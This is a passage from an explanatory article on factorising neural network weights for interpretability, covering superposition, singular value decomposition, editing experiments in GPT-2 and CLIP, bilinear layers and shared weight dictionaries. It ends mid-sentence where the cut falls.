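# Factorising neural network weights into components: whether the parts can be read, are modular and can be edited

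## What it means to factorise a network's weights

A trained neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, which are large tables of numbers, called matrices, that training adjusts until the network does its task well. Factorising a matrix means rewriting it as a sum or product of simpler parts. Engineers have long done this to compress data or speed up calculation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, do it hoping that the parts are the working pieces of the algorithm the network has learned.

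Neurons, whole layers and attention heads (the units that move information between words in a language model) often fail to match any single intelligible computation, which is the starting point of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026). A neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate, as *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) points out, but it is far longer than it needs to be, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Accuracy alone is therefore easy to achieve, and the difficulty is finding accurate parts that also mean something.

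### A matrix as a sum of reading and writing

A network's state at any point is a list of numbers called the activation vector, $x$. A weight matrix $W$ turns it into another list, $y = Wx$. In the 67-million-parameter language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, one matrix maps 768 numbers to 3,072, so it holds about 2.4 million weights. Between matrices, networks apply simple nonlinear functions such as the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero.

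The simplest nonzero matrix is a rank-one matrix, the outer product $uv^\top$ of two vectors. Applied to an activation it gives

$$(uv^\top)x = (v^\top x)\,u .$$

The bracket on the right is a single number that measures how much of $x$ lies along $v$. The matrix outputs $u$ multiplied by that number, so *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes $v$ as the direction a component reads and $u$ as the direction it writes. If $x$ is perpendicular to $v$, the component contributes nothing on that input, however large its entries are.

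Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices, $W = u_1v_1^\top + u_2v_2^\top + \dots$, and its output is the sum of their outputs. The smallest number of terms needed is the rank of $W$, which never exceeds the number of rows or columns. The sum can also have more terms than this, and there is a good reason to use more.

### More features than dimensions

The reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five input features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions in a pentagon. Five directions in a plane cannot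 all be perpendicular, so each feature, when present, also registers faintly as some of the others. The network can tolerate this interference because sparse features seldom occur together and because a nonlinearity can filter out small false signals.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example, which uses one dimension. Let two features each equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently, and store only their difference, $h = f_1 - f_2$. Then $h$ is positive when only the first feature is on and negative when only the second is. A pair of ReLUs recovers both features unless both are on at once, which happens with probability $p^2$, or once in 400 inputs when $p$ is 0.05. The best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features become.

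A neuron that responds to several features is weaker evidence of superposition than it seems. Shi and colleagues take two features, each aligned with a different neuron, and rotate both by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other.

Superposition matters for factorisation because the number of jobs a matrix performs can exceed its rank. The matrix that squeezes five features into two dimensions has rank two, but each of its five columns is used only when the corresponding feature is present. Braun and colleagues therefore propose five rank-one components, each reading one input feature and writing that feature's column. The singular value decomposition, the standard factorisation into mutually perpendicular parts, yields at most two components here. For the same reason, Bushnaq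 and colleagues allow more components than a matrix has rows or columns.

### Removing a part and measuring the damage

Researchers test whether a network needs a part by ablating it (deleting it, shrinking it, or fixing its contribution at its average value) and running the network again. For a rank-one component, deletion means subtracting $uv^\top$ from $W$. The result can depend on what else is removed at the same time. Suppose two components push the output in opposite directions by equal amounts. Deleting either one alone changes the output, but deleting both does not. Bushnaq and colleagues count both as important in this case, since a test that only removed them together would miss them.

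Cross-entropy, or CE, is one of two numbers that recur in measurements of the damage. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). CE is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over a text, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A model scores 0.69 nats on a token to which it gave a probability of one half, and 4.6 nats if the probability was one in a hundred. The 67-million-parameter model averages 2.71 nats on text held back from training, about the same as an even guess among 15 tokens.

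KL divergence compares two predicted distributions. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two models give to each token, weighted by the first model's probabilities, and it is zero only when the distributions are the same. It can therefore show that an altered model's predictions differ from the original's even when both models have the same CE, which measures how well a model predicts the text. CE can stay the same if the altered model predicts some tokens better and others worse.

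Either measure can show fidelity, meaning that the factorised model gives nearly the same outputs as the original, but not that it computes them in the same way. Bushnaq and colleagues call this stronger property mechanistic faithfulness, and say that good reconstruction is necessary but not sufficient for it.

### Why some researchers moved from activations to weights

Most work on superposition has analysed activations rather than weights. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that reconstructs an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which contains many more directions than the vector has dimensions. A transcoder has a similar form but predicts a layer's output from its input, so that a sparse and simpler function can stand in for the layer. Both have been scaled much further than weight methods. Shi and colleagues count more than 400 openly available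 autoencoders for the Gemma 2 model family, and cite a dictionary of 34 million entries for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 12 million of them live.

The Apollo Research post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that decomposing activations in isolation is likely to find features of the activations, which capture statistical structure in the data passing through the model, rather than the features that the model's own computations use. Bushnaq and colleagues add that a transcoder is a function of a different form from the layer it replaces, so a finding about the transcoder is hard to turn into a change to the weights.

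Braun and colleagues' third argument is a thought experiment about a layer that only applies one linear map in $d$ dimensions. A transcoder can always describe this layer with more and narrower features, because a larger dictionary allows sparser activity, so the description grows although the layer has not changed. This is a form of feature splitting. Components that must add up to the original weights cannot keep splitting in this way, and according to Braun and colleagues, the best solution would be a single component holding the whole map.

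Superposition also complicates the analysis of weights. When features overlap, the apparent connection between two features through a weight matrix includes contributions from every feature that overlaps with them. Weight decomposition is supposed to separate the real connections from this contamination, but Shi and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether it does in a setting where the contamination is known.

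Despite the argument between them, the two approaches also overlap. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder can count as a special case of weight decomposition, and their own method uses activations to decide which components of the weights to learn, because the weights alone do not determine the choice.

### One matrix, many exact answers

Write a matrix as a product of two others, $W = AB$. The columns of $A$ are then write directions and the rows of $B$ are read directions. Take any invertible matrix $R$ of the right size and insert it together with its inverse:

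$$W = AB = (AR)(R^{-1}B).$$

Two factorisations of a weight matrix can have the same product even if all their read and write directions differ. MathWorld's *Rank Factorization* gives this as the reason such factorisations are generally not unique. Elhage and colleagues describe the same freedom inside a network. If you transform the vectors that represent words by an invertible matrix and undo the transformation in the weights that follow, you get an identical model in different coordinates.

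A two-by-two example shows how much is at stake. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

One way to split it is by columns. The first component reads the first coordinate of the input and writes $(3,1)$; the second reads the second coordinate and writes $(1,3)$:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Another way uses the diagonal directions $q_1 = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $q_2 = (1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The matrix stretches anything along $q_1$ by 4 and anything along $q_2$ by 2, so it is 4 times the projection onto $q_1$ plus 2 times the projection onto $q_2$:

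$$W = 4\,q_1q_1^\top + 2\,q_2q_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $R$ that converts the column split into the diagonal one has columns $q_1$ and $q_2$. Both sums are exact, but they divide the computation differently, as two inputs show.

| Input | Output | Column components write | Diagonal components write |
|---|---|---|---|
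| (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) and (0, 0) | (2, 2) and (1, −1) |
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (3, 1) and (1, 3) | (4, 4) and (0, 0) |

On the input (1, 0), the column split needs one component and the diagonal split needs two. On (1, 1), it is the other way round. If the matrix only ever receives inputs with one nonzero coordinate, the columns look like the real parts, but if it receives mostly multiples of (1, 1) and (1, −1), the diagonals do. The four numbers in $W$ are the same in both cases, so neither inspecting them nor reaching a reconstruction error of zero can determine which split is right. The ambiguity grows when the number of components may exceed the rank, because any rank-one matrix and its negative can then be added as two extra components. These cancel each other and do nothing else, so the sum stays exact.

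### Constraints that select an answer

A method needs a further constraint to pick one answer out of the many. One option is orthogonality, which requires the read directions to be perpendicular to one another, and the write directions too. In the example, this rules out the columns, since $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$ are not perpendicular, and leaves the diagonals. The singular value decomposition imposes this constraint. SAS's *On the nonuniqueness of low-rank matrix factors* (2026) explains that the decomposition is unique once a rule fixes the signs, provided that the strengths of the parts (4 and 2 here) differ. If $W$ stretched everything by 3, any perpendicular pair would work equally well.

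Preferring sparse factors gives the opposite answer, the column split. That split writes $W$ as the product of $W$ itself and the identity matrix, and two of the eight entries in these factors are zero, while the corresponding factors of the diagonal split contain no zeros. Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD) applies this preference to both factors of a large matrix.

A method can also require several layers to share their parts. Suppose another layer has the matrix with rows $(5,-1)$ and $(-1,5)$, which is 4 times the projection onto $q_1$ plus 6 times the projection onto $q_2$. The first matrix alone does not determine a unique pair of rank-one atoms, but if the same two atoms must rebuild both matrices, with only the coefficients changing between layers, they have to be those two projections, up to scale.

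The remaining constraint, sparse use, is that the network should need as few components as possible on any given input. Methods that train components through ablation rely on it. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a plain-language account from the company whose researchers led the work on the 67-million-parameter model, explains that removing the weights that encode Paris as the capital of France should not affect the network's output on a prompt unrelated to France. Sparse use is the only one of the four constraints that depends by definition on the inputs, so only it could distinguish the two situations in the table. It also takes the most computation to check, because checking it requires running the network.

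A constraint makes a factorisation unique but not necessarily correct. Orthogonality and sparsity constraints give different factorisations of the same matrix of four numbers, so at least one of them must give the wrong parts for some network that contains that matrix. We need evidence from outside the factorisation to tell whether a constraint finds the parts a network really uses.

### Readable, modular, editable

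What evidence it needs depends on the claim, and there are three that writers on the subject tend to run together.

A component is readable if a person can say what it does. Researchers usually test this by looking at the inputs on which the component is active. Cao and colleagues give a language model four such inputs and one from a different component, and ask it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing succeeds one time in five. A good score shows that the component responds to something coherent, but the test doesn't measure what the component outputs, so they also check whether the feature it most affects downstream has a similar meaning. Such tests also need controls. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

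Modularity is the claim that the components work as separable units. Testing it requires ablating many combinations of components. Removing any subset of the components that an input supposedly does not need should leave the output nearly unchanged, while removing a needed one should degrade the output. A perfectly readable component can fail this test, for instance because its effect depends on whether another component is present to cancel it.

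A component is editable if a researcher can change it with predictable results. With any factorisation, the effect on the matrix itself is predictable. If we replace $(3,1)$ in the column split with another vector, simple arithmetic gives the matrix's new output for every input. It doesn't tell us what the whole model will do after all the later layers have acted on the difference. A test should therefore state the intended change beforehand, and measure both that change and the side effects on unrelated inputs. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, for example, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) report deleting and rewiring memorised sequences in a 12-block language model with negligible effects elsewhere. However, the explanation behind a clean edit can still be wrong. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* demonstrates, for interventions on activations,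 that a change can have exactly the intended effect on behaviour and still mislead the researcher about how the model normally produces that behaviour.

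## Singular value decomposition and what its directions show

Every matrix has a singular value decomposition (SVD), with perpendicular read directions and perpendicular write directions, and computing it takes no data or training. The SVD is therefore the easiest way to look for meaningful parts in a network's weights, and a convenient control for learned factorisations such as SWD.

### Directions in order of strength

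The SVD writes a matrix as

$$W = \sigma_1 u_1v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2v_2^\top + \dots,$$

where every $v_i$ is a read direction of length one and every $u_i$ is a write direction of length one. The numbers $\sigma_i$ are the singular values. They are never negative, and they run from largest to smallest. An input of length one that lies exactly along $v_i$ produces the output $\sigma_i u_i$, so a singular value is the gain of its component. (Papers that treat activations as rows rather than columns swap the terms "left" and "right" singular vector, which is a good reason to say "read" and "write" instead.)

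The first component has the largest gain the matrix gives any input. The second has the largest gain among inputs perpendicular to $v_1$, and so on. No matrix of rank $k$ is closer to $W$ in squared error than the sum of the first $k$ components. The two-by-two matrix of the previous section has singular values 4 and 2. Their squares add up to 20, the same as the squares of its four entries, so the first component alone accounts for 16/20, or 80%, of that sum.

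That is exactly what compression needs, but it doesn't guarantee that the network's own operations lie along these directions.

### From a direction to a list of tokens

People can't directly interpret a direction in a space of a thousand dimensions, but transformers, the networks behind current language models, provide a way to translate one into tokens. Each layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. At the end, the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector per token in the vocabulary, turns the residual stream into predictions. The inner product of the residual stream with a token's vector is that token's logit, the score from which its probability is calculated. Any other direction in the residual stream can be compared with the token vectors in the same way.

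For an attention head in GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer language model, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Multiply the head's value matrix, which compresses the residual stream to 64 numbers, by its output matrix, which expands them again. The product is the value-output matrix. It determines what information the head moves from one token to another, while a separate query-key matrix determines which tokens it moves information between.
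2. Take the SVD of the product. Because everything passes through 64 numbers, there are at most 64 components.
3. Pick a component and compute the inner product of its write direction with the vector of each of the roughly 50,000 tokens.
4. Sort the results. The tokens at the top are those whose logits the component directly raises when it is active.

An MLP, the other kind of block in a transformer, has two matrices with a nonlinearity between them. The first matrix reads from the residual stream and the second writes to it, so the first matrix's read directions and the second's write directions can be translated into tokens. The other side of each matrix corresponds to the MLP's hidden neurons, which have no such translation.

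The translation assumes that a component's output reaches the unembedding largely unchanged. This is reasonable for the last layer, but becomes less reasonable the earlier the layer is.

### Readable directions in GPT-2

Beren Millidge and Sid Black, at the company Conjecture, were the first to read the singular vectors of transformer weights in this way, in 2022. *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* proposed using the SVD to interpret image networks in the same year.

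In one head in layer 22 of GPT-2 medium, Millidge and Black found separate directions whose top tokens concerned writing, recordings, newspapers or social media. The top tokens of a head's strongest direction were often all very common words. Random matrices gave no themes, so the method does not produce themes from just any matrix.

To measure how common such directions are, they labelled 40 from the first MLP matrix of each layer by hand, 960 in all, which took about six hours. They counted a direction as readable if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. The share of readable directions rose with depth, from a minority around layer 5 and below to an estimated 70–80% of the strongest 50 in the later layers.

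They also had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of every MLP matrix in the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2, and used a second prompt to check each label. Often 40–50% of the directions were readable in early layers and 80–90% in late ones. Human labels became less favourable as the singular values fell, but GPT-3's stayed level. Millidge and Black thought GPT-3 was probably biased towards finding a theme, so the trend with depth is more reliable than the percentages.

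In the smallest GPT-2, interpretable attention heads were spread more unevenly across layers. In *Traveling Words*, Molina (2023) examined the value-output matrices in three of the model's 12 layers, looking at both read and write directions. He found no interpretable pattern in any of the 12 heads of layer 0. In layer 5 he found only one interpretable head, which dealt with politics and chemistry. In layer 11, the last, nine of the 12 heads were interpretable. One of these specialised in jobs and industries, with components that read "Dairy" and wrote "USDA", or read "trading" and wrote "Sales".

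Molina judged whole heads and Millidge and Black judged single MLP directions, so their counts are not comparable, but both counts rise with depth. The most likely reason is that the last layers write almost directly to the unembedding, while an early layer's output mostly serves as input to later layers. An unreadable token list from layer 0 doesn't, on its own, show whether the direction does nothing coherent or does something coherent that output tokens are poorly suited to describe.

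### Signs, near-ties and overlaps

A readable list can also mislead, because the signs in an SVD are arbitrary. The matrices $uv^\top$ and $(-u)(-v)^\top$ are equal, so the SVD does not determine which end of a direction is positive. Molina kept whichever end of the write direction lay closest to some token, but both ends can matter, since a component writes $-u$ whenever its input lies along $-v$. Millidge and Black found a direction in layer 22 with words for fire at one end and words for ice at the other. Deleting that component removes both features.

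Near-equal singular values cause more trouble. Take a matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 1.01 and the second by 1. Its singular directions are the coordinate axes. Now add 0.01 to both of the other entries:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The directions turn by an angle $\theta$ of about 32 degrees, since $\tan 2\theta = 2(0.01)/(1.01-1) = 2$. With a first entry of 2 instead of 1.01, the same change would turn them by about half a degree. When two singular values are exactly equal, the decomposition determines only the plane containing their two directions, so a separate label for each direction would describe an arbitrary choice. Millidge and Black reported that a head's singular values decline slowly, which suggests that neighbouring values are often close.

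One could choose the rotation by a different criterion. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) observe that neurons with a single coherent concept have high kurtosis over the vocabulary, meaning that a few tokens score far from all the rest. Their method, ROTATE, optimises rotations for this property without running any text through the model. This makes the choice of rotation less arbitrary, but because token scores help to choose the directions, a coherent token list is weaker evidence that the directions come from the model rather than from the method.

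Because the SVD's components must be orthogonal, it cannot exactly separate mechanisms whose directions overlap. Suppose a matrix does two jobs: when the first input feature is present it writes $(1, 0)$, and when the second is present it writes $(0.6, 0.8)$. The SVD returns one component that reads the sum of the features, with singular value 1.26, and another that reads their difference, with singular value 0.63. Each job is spread evenly over both components. Shrinking the overlap from 0.6 to 0.01 doesn't help, since the components still read the sum and the difference. The SVD comes close to separating two jobs like these only if their strengths differ by much more than they overlap.

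With superposition, as in the five-feature toy model, separation is impossible from the start, because there are more jobs than singular directions.

### When singular directions match features

These objections would be weaker if training made the relevant features perpendicular. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) work out when it does. They study an attention head's query-key matrix $\Omega$, which assigns a score $r^\top\Omega s$ to a pair of tokens with activation vectors $r$ and $s$. The head attends most to the pairs with the highest scores.

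Suppose the head should give a pair a high score exactly when feature $x_1$ is present in the first token and feature $y_1$ in the second. Franco and colleagues prove that training then produces a matrix of rank one, whose two singular directions are proportional to

$$\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \Sigma_Y^{-1}y_1 .$$

Here $\Sigma_X = XX^\top$, where the columns of $X$ are all the features that can occur in the first token, and $\Sigma_Y$ is defined the same way for the second token. If the features spread evenly in all directions, $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ are multiples of the identity, and the singular directions are exactly $x_1$ and $y_1$.

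An example shows what happens otherwise. Suppose the first token has only two possible features, $x_1 = (1,0)$ and $x_2 = (1,1)/\sqrt2$, which are 45 degrees apart. The formula gives the direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. This direction must be perpendicular to $x_2$ so that $x_2$ does not affect the score, but it is then 45 degrees from $x_1$. A researcher who took the singular direction for the feature would have the wrong direction, even though the head detects $x_1$ perfectly.

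To see what training does to the features, Franco and colleagues added an attention head to the toy model of superposition. In a run with 100 features in 50 dimensions, 40 features mattered to the head, in 20 pairs, and all 40 ended up aligned with singular directions. They also became perpendicular to the other features, which reduces interference. So in this setting the network meets the SVD's constraint. It helped that each pair had a different target strength, from 26 down to 7, because the SVD could have mixed pairs of equal strength.

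They then froze the features and spread them increasingly unevenly, over the range of unevenness they had estimated for GPT-2. Near the upper end of that range, the average cosine similarity between features and singular directions was above 0.75. This is far better than chance, though a cosine of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of 41 degrees.

Nobody knows the true features in a real model, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. The score splits into one term per component, $\sigma_k(r^\top u_k)(v_k^\top s)$, and if features align with singular directions, a few terms should account for most of the score. They looked at heads in the language model Pythia-160M that earlier work had tied to indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One to four components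 were typically enough to reproduce a head's preference for the token it attended to. When they rotated the singular vectors at random and kept the singular values, the score was no longer concentrated in a few components, so a few large singular values cannot have caused the concentration.

This is good evidence that the SVD basis is special for those heads, but weaker evidence that each direction is a feature, because the test detects only a by-product of alignment and not every head showed this by-product strongly.

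### A large singular value is not a large role

In Pythia, the components that contributed most to attention often had some of the smallest singular values. This can happen because a component's output is its singular value, or gain, multiplied by how far the input lies along its read direction.

In GPT-2 small, by contrast, a direction with a large singular value and feminine top tokens barely distinguishes masculine from feminine prompts. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) studied how the model chooses between "he" and "she" after prompts like "So David is a really great friend, isn't". One direction in the last layer has a singular value of 22.07, and its top tokens include "herself", "Her" and "hers", but its average activation is 0.755 in masculine prompts and 0.774 in feminine ones. A direction in layer 10 has a singular value of only 9.15, but its average activation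 goes from −0.273 in masculine prompts to 0.652 in feminine ones. Multiplied by the singular values, these differences change the output by about 0.4 along the first direction and about 8.5 along the second.

Ahmad and colleagues therefore used training to select the directions. They took the SVD of the attention and MLP matrices throughout the model and multiplied each singular value by a learned mask between 0 and 1. They trained the masks to keep the KL divergence from the original predictions low while pushing as many masks as possible towards zero. The mask for the large feminine direction ended up almost exactly zero. The learned masks also gave much lower KL divergence than keeping the directions with the largest singular values.

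| Task | Directions masked out | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / original | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Later year in a date range | 95.2% | 0.23 | not applicable | 0.33 |
| Gender pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

The masked model nearly matches the original only on the pronoun task. On the year task, it clearly did not reproduce the original's choices, but an exact match of 0.33 does not necessarily mean that two thirds of its answers were wrong, because many completions are valid.

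Except in the query-key matrices, masked directions still received input, taken from a slightly altered prompt with a different answer, so they were not deleted. The table therefore supports the claim that a few directions carry most of the difference between the two prompts. The other 91% or more still supply whatever the prompts have in common, which the model may well need.

Ahmad and colleagues found directions with different apparent roles inside one head that matters for the indirect-object task. On the seventh direction, names scored 3.52 on average and verbs such as "went" and "gave" scored −4.44. The 28th responded preferentially to names, often more strongly at their first mention than at their second. The first direction responded mainly to the opening token of the text, a pattern that recurred in other heads. If these readings are right, a head does several things at once and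 is too coarse a unit of analysis. But the readings are based on activations for prompts from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues say that the causal role of each direction remains open.

### What happens when someone changes a direction

Millidge and Black deleted a direction labelled "fire" from a head in layer 22. On a prompt that called for the word "fire", this lowered the word's log-probability much more than removing other directions from the same head did. Removing a direction labelled "ice" raised it. The effects were specific and matched the labels, but they were seldom large enough to change the model's overall behaviour. Millidge and Black attributed this to the processing being spread over many layers.

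Ahmad and colleagues also computed each gender direction's average activation in masculine and in feminine prompts. They then replaced the activations in masculine prompts with the feminine averages, and did the reverse for feminine prompts. This flipped 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she" in masculine prompts, but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he" in feminine prompts.

The pronoun flipped in nearly all prompts only when the change was amplified. With the change doubled, the flip rates were 100% and 67%, and at five times its size both reached 100%. At 20 times, the gap between the two pronouns' logits went from about 2.5 in favour of "he" to about 42 in favour of "she", far outside anything the model produces by itself. The flips that Ahmad and colleagues describe as perfect occurred only with amplification. A large enough change along a direction that raises "she" will produce "she"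 whether or not the model normally uses that direction to choose the pronoun. The unamplified swap is therefore more informative, and it shows that the selected directions account for much of the choice in masculine prompts but little of it in feminine ones.

Ahmad and colleagues left the weights alone and added the computed difference to the final residual stream, so the change skipped all the layers that normally come between a head in layer 9 and the output. This is another reason to be careful about calling it a weight edit.

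The best evidence on actually changing weights comes from a vision model. CLIP is a pair of networks that map images and captions into one shared space, where a picture and its description are close together. Any phrase has a position in this space, so singular directions can be described with phrases as well as single tokens. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, decomposed the value-output matrices of the 64 heads in the last four layers of a CLIP image network, which gave 64 directions per head. They described each write direction as a weighted sum of a few phrases from a large list of concepts. The phrases for one direction were "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and those for another included "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

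The procedure adds phrases one at a time, choosing each to match the part of the direction that is still unexplained, with a bonus for resembling phrases already on the list. Because this bonus is partly responsible for the lists' coherence, a high coherence rating from a language model proves little. Gentile and colleagues also ran a more convincing test, in which they replaced the last layer's singular directions with reconstructions built from the phrases. The model classified images almost as well as before.

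Gentile and colleagues then used the descriptions to choose edits. The Waterbirds dataset shows birds against backgrounds that don't match their habitats, which causes errors in a model that relies on the background. A language model picked out the directions whose phrases were about backgrounds, and the researchers set their singular values to zero.

| CLIP version | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
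|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random directions removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed, chosen by an activation-based method | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background directions removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The labels were clearly more informative than random choice, and nobody adjusted them after seeing the results on the birds. But most of the benefit did not require the SVD, since removing entire heads came within 2.6 points of the same worst-group accuracy.

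Other edits did much less, so a readable label did not guarantee that editing a direction would be useful. Strengthening directions relevant to a task and weakening the others raised accuracy by 1.0 point on flowers, 0.8 on textures and 0.3 on aircraft. Suppressing directions linked to nudity and violence was meant to make CLIP return safe results for unsafe queries, but the success rate rose only from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for image queries. A model trained specifically for this purpose reached 46.3% and 62.3%. Unsafe content may be spread over more directions than backgrounds are, or it may enter in layers that the edit did not change.

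### Bringing the nonlinearity into the decomposition

These methods decompose one matrix at a time, which suits the value-output matrix because it contains no nonlinearity. MLPs do contain one, so they are harder to analyse this way. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) introduces Native Network Anatomy (NaNA), a framework that splits the MLP matrices into "detector-effector units". Each unit couples a singular vector that detects an input pattern to a vector that encodes what to output. A companion procedure estimates how much each unit directly contributes to a prediction. In tests on the GPT-2 family, NaNA identified the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that need training, such as sparse autoencoders.

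SVD is fast and reproduces each weight matrix exactly, but it may not show what the block as a whole computes. The nonlinearity in the middle of the block acts on each hidden neuron separately, and a singular direction usually involves many neurons. Suppose that one component sends 2 to a neuron and another sends −3. A ReLU outputs 0 for their sum, but it would output 2 for the first component alone and 0 for the second, so the separate outputs do not add up to the neuron's actual output.

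Bilinear layers avoid the problem by changing the network. Instead of passing numbers through a fixed curve, such a layer computes two linear functions of its input and multiplies them, so that its $k$th output is

$$g_k(x) = (a_k^\top x)(b_k^\top x).$$

This is still nonlinear, since doubling the input quadruples the output, but the weights describe it completely. Multiplying out the brackets gives one coefficient for every combination of an output and two input coordinates, and together these form a three-dimensional table, or third-order tensor. For any output direction of interest, the table reduces to an ordinary symmetric matrix $Q$, and the layer's output along that direction is $x^\top Qx$. A symmetric matrix has an eigendecomposition into perpendicular directions $q_i$ with strengths $\lambda_i$, which gives

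$$x^\top Qx = \lambda_1(q_1^\top x)^2 + \lambda_2(q_2^\top x)^2 + \dots$$

Each term now covers the whole path from input to output, nonlinearity included. The arbitrary signs no longer matter either, because squaring removes them.

Pearce and colleagues applied this decomposition in a 2025 ICLR paper. They found that a small number of eigenvectors captured interpretable structure in image classification, language modelling and toy tasks. They could also use the weights alone to construct adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool the network), detect overfitting, and identify small circuits in a language model. These uses are more demanding than labelling a direction, because an adversarial example can be tested on the network.

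Even so, the directions are still perpendicular, and a simple product shows what that can do. If a layer computes $x_1x_2$, which acts like a test for whether both features are present, the eigendecomposition turns it into

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac12\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 .$$

The formula is exact, but neither term on its own computes whether both features are present. If only $x_1$ is present, both terms are active and cancel, so deleting either one would make the layer respond to a single feature. The decomposition also requires a network trained with bilinear layers. Pearce and colleagues argue that these layers can replace the usual activation functions directly, but a model without them, such as GPT-2, would have to be retrained first.

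## Dictionaries of atoms shared across layers or gradients

The singular value decomposition treats each matrix separately, but a transformer is a stack of similar blocks, and the corresponding matrices in different blocks may have a lot in common. A weight dictionary builds all of these matrices from one small set of shared atoms. Engineers have mostly used such dictionaries to make models smaller. Other researchers have learned dictionaries of gradients, hoping to find out what a model has learned in training.

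### Twelve matrices from four atoms

In a weight dictionary, the matrix of layer $l$ is a weighted sum of $S$ common matrices:

$$W_l = \sum_{s=1}^{S} c_{l,s}\,D_s .$$

Each atom $D_s$ is a matrix of the same shape as $W_l$ and can have any rank. All layers use the same atoms, and the only parameters specific to layer $l$ are its coefficients $c_{l,s}$, one per atom.

*Share Your Attention* (Zhussip, Shopkhoev and colleagues, 2025) builds attention's query, key, value and output matrices in this way. Its smallest model has 12 layers, and each of these matrices is 768 by 768. The 12 query matrices would normally hold $12 \times 768^2$ numbers, about 7.08 million. Four atoms hold $4 \times 768^2$, about 2.36 million, and the coefficients add only 48 more. Using a separate dictionary for each of the four kinds of matrix reduces the whole model from 109.5 to 90.6 million parameters.

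Zhussip and colleagues trained these dictionaries' atoms and coefficients together from scratch on the ordinary language-modelling loss, rather than approximating the weights of an existing model. During training, a small auxiliary network generated the coefficients, which kept them from changing erratically. Afterwards, they discarded the network and kept its coefficients. They did not require the atoms to be perpendicular or to have a fixed size.

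The resulting models performed about as well as ordinary ones trained on the same amount of text. (Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, so lower is better.)

| Model size | Average accuracy, ordinary / shared atoms | WikiText perplexity, ordinary / shared atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 110 million | 33.5% / 33.7% | 76.1 / 72.8 |
| 335 million | 37.3% / 37.4% | 44.5 / 45.0 |
| 729 million | 42.1% / 41.3% | 30.9 / 31.3 |

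The smallest model's lead in accuracy means little, since both versions scored 23% on one of the eight tests, where guessing among the four options would average 25%. Its lower perplexity is better evidence. At the largest size, sharing makes both accuracy and perplexity slightly worse.

So a network can work well when its layers are built from common atoms, but this doesn't show whether ordinary networks have such atoms. An experiment by Zhussip and colleagues on pretrained models is more relevant. They divided the layers into groups, computed perpendicular atoms for each group with an SVD, and gave each layer its own low-rank correction. Removing 20% of the attention weights of Llama 3.1 8B this way lowered average accuracy only from 70.9% to 70.1%. However, this result seems to depend heavily on the corrections. In a smaller Llama model with six groups, a second atom per group left less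 room for corrections, and perplexity rose from 12.6 to 18.0. Much of what those layers contain is apparently specific to each layer.

### Mixing the atoms

Even an exact dictionary with excellent compression doesn't determine what its atoms are. Suppose two layers have the matrices

$$W_1 = 3D_1 + D_2, \qquad W_2 = D_1 + 3D_2 .$$

Now define two other atoms, $A = D_1 + D_2$ and $B = D_1 - D_2$. The same matrices are

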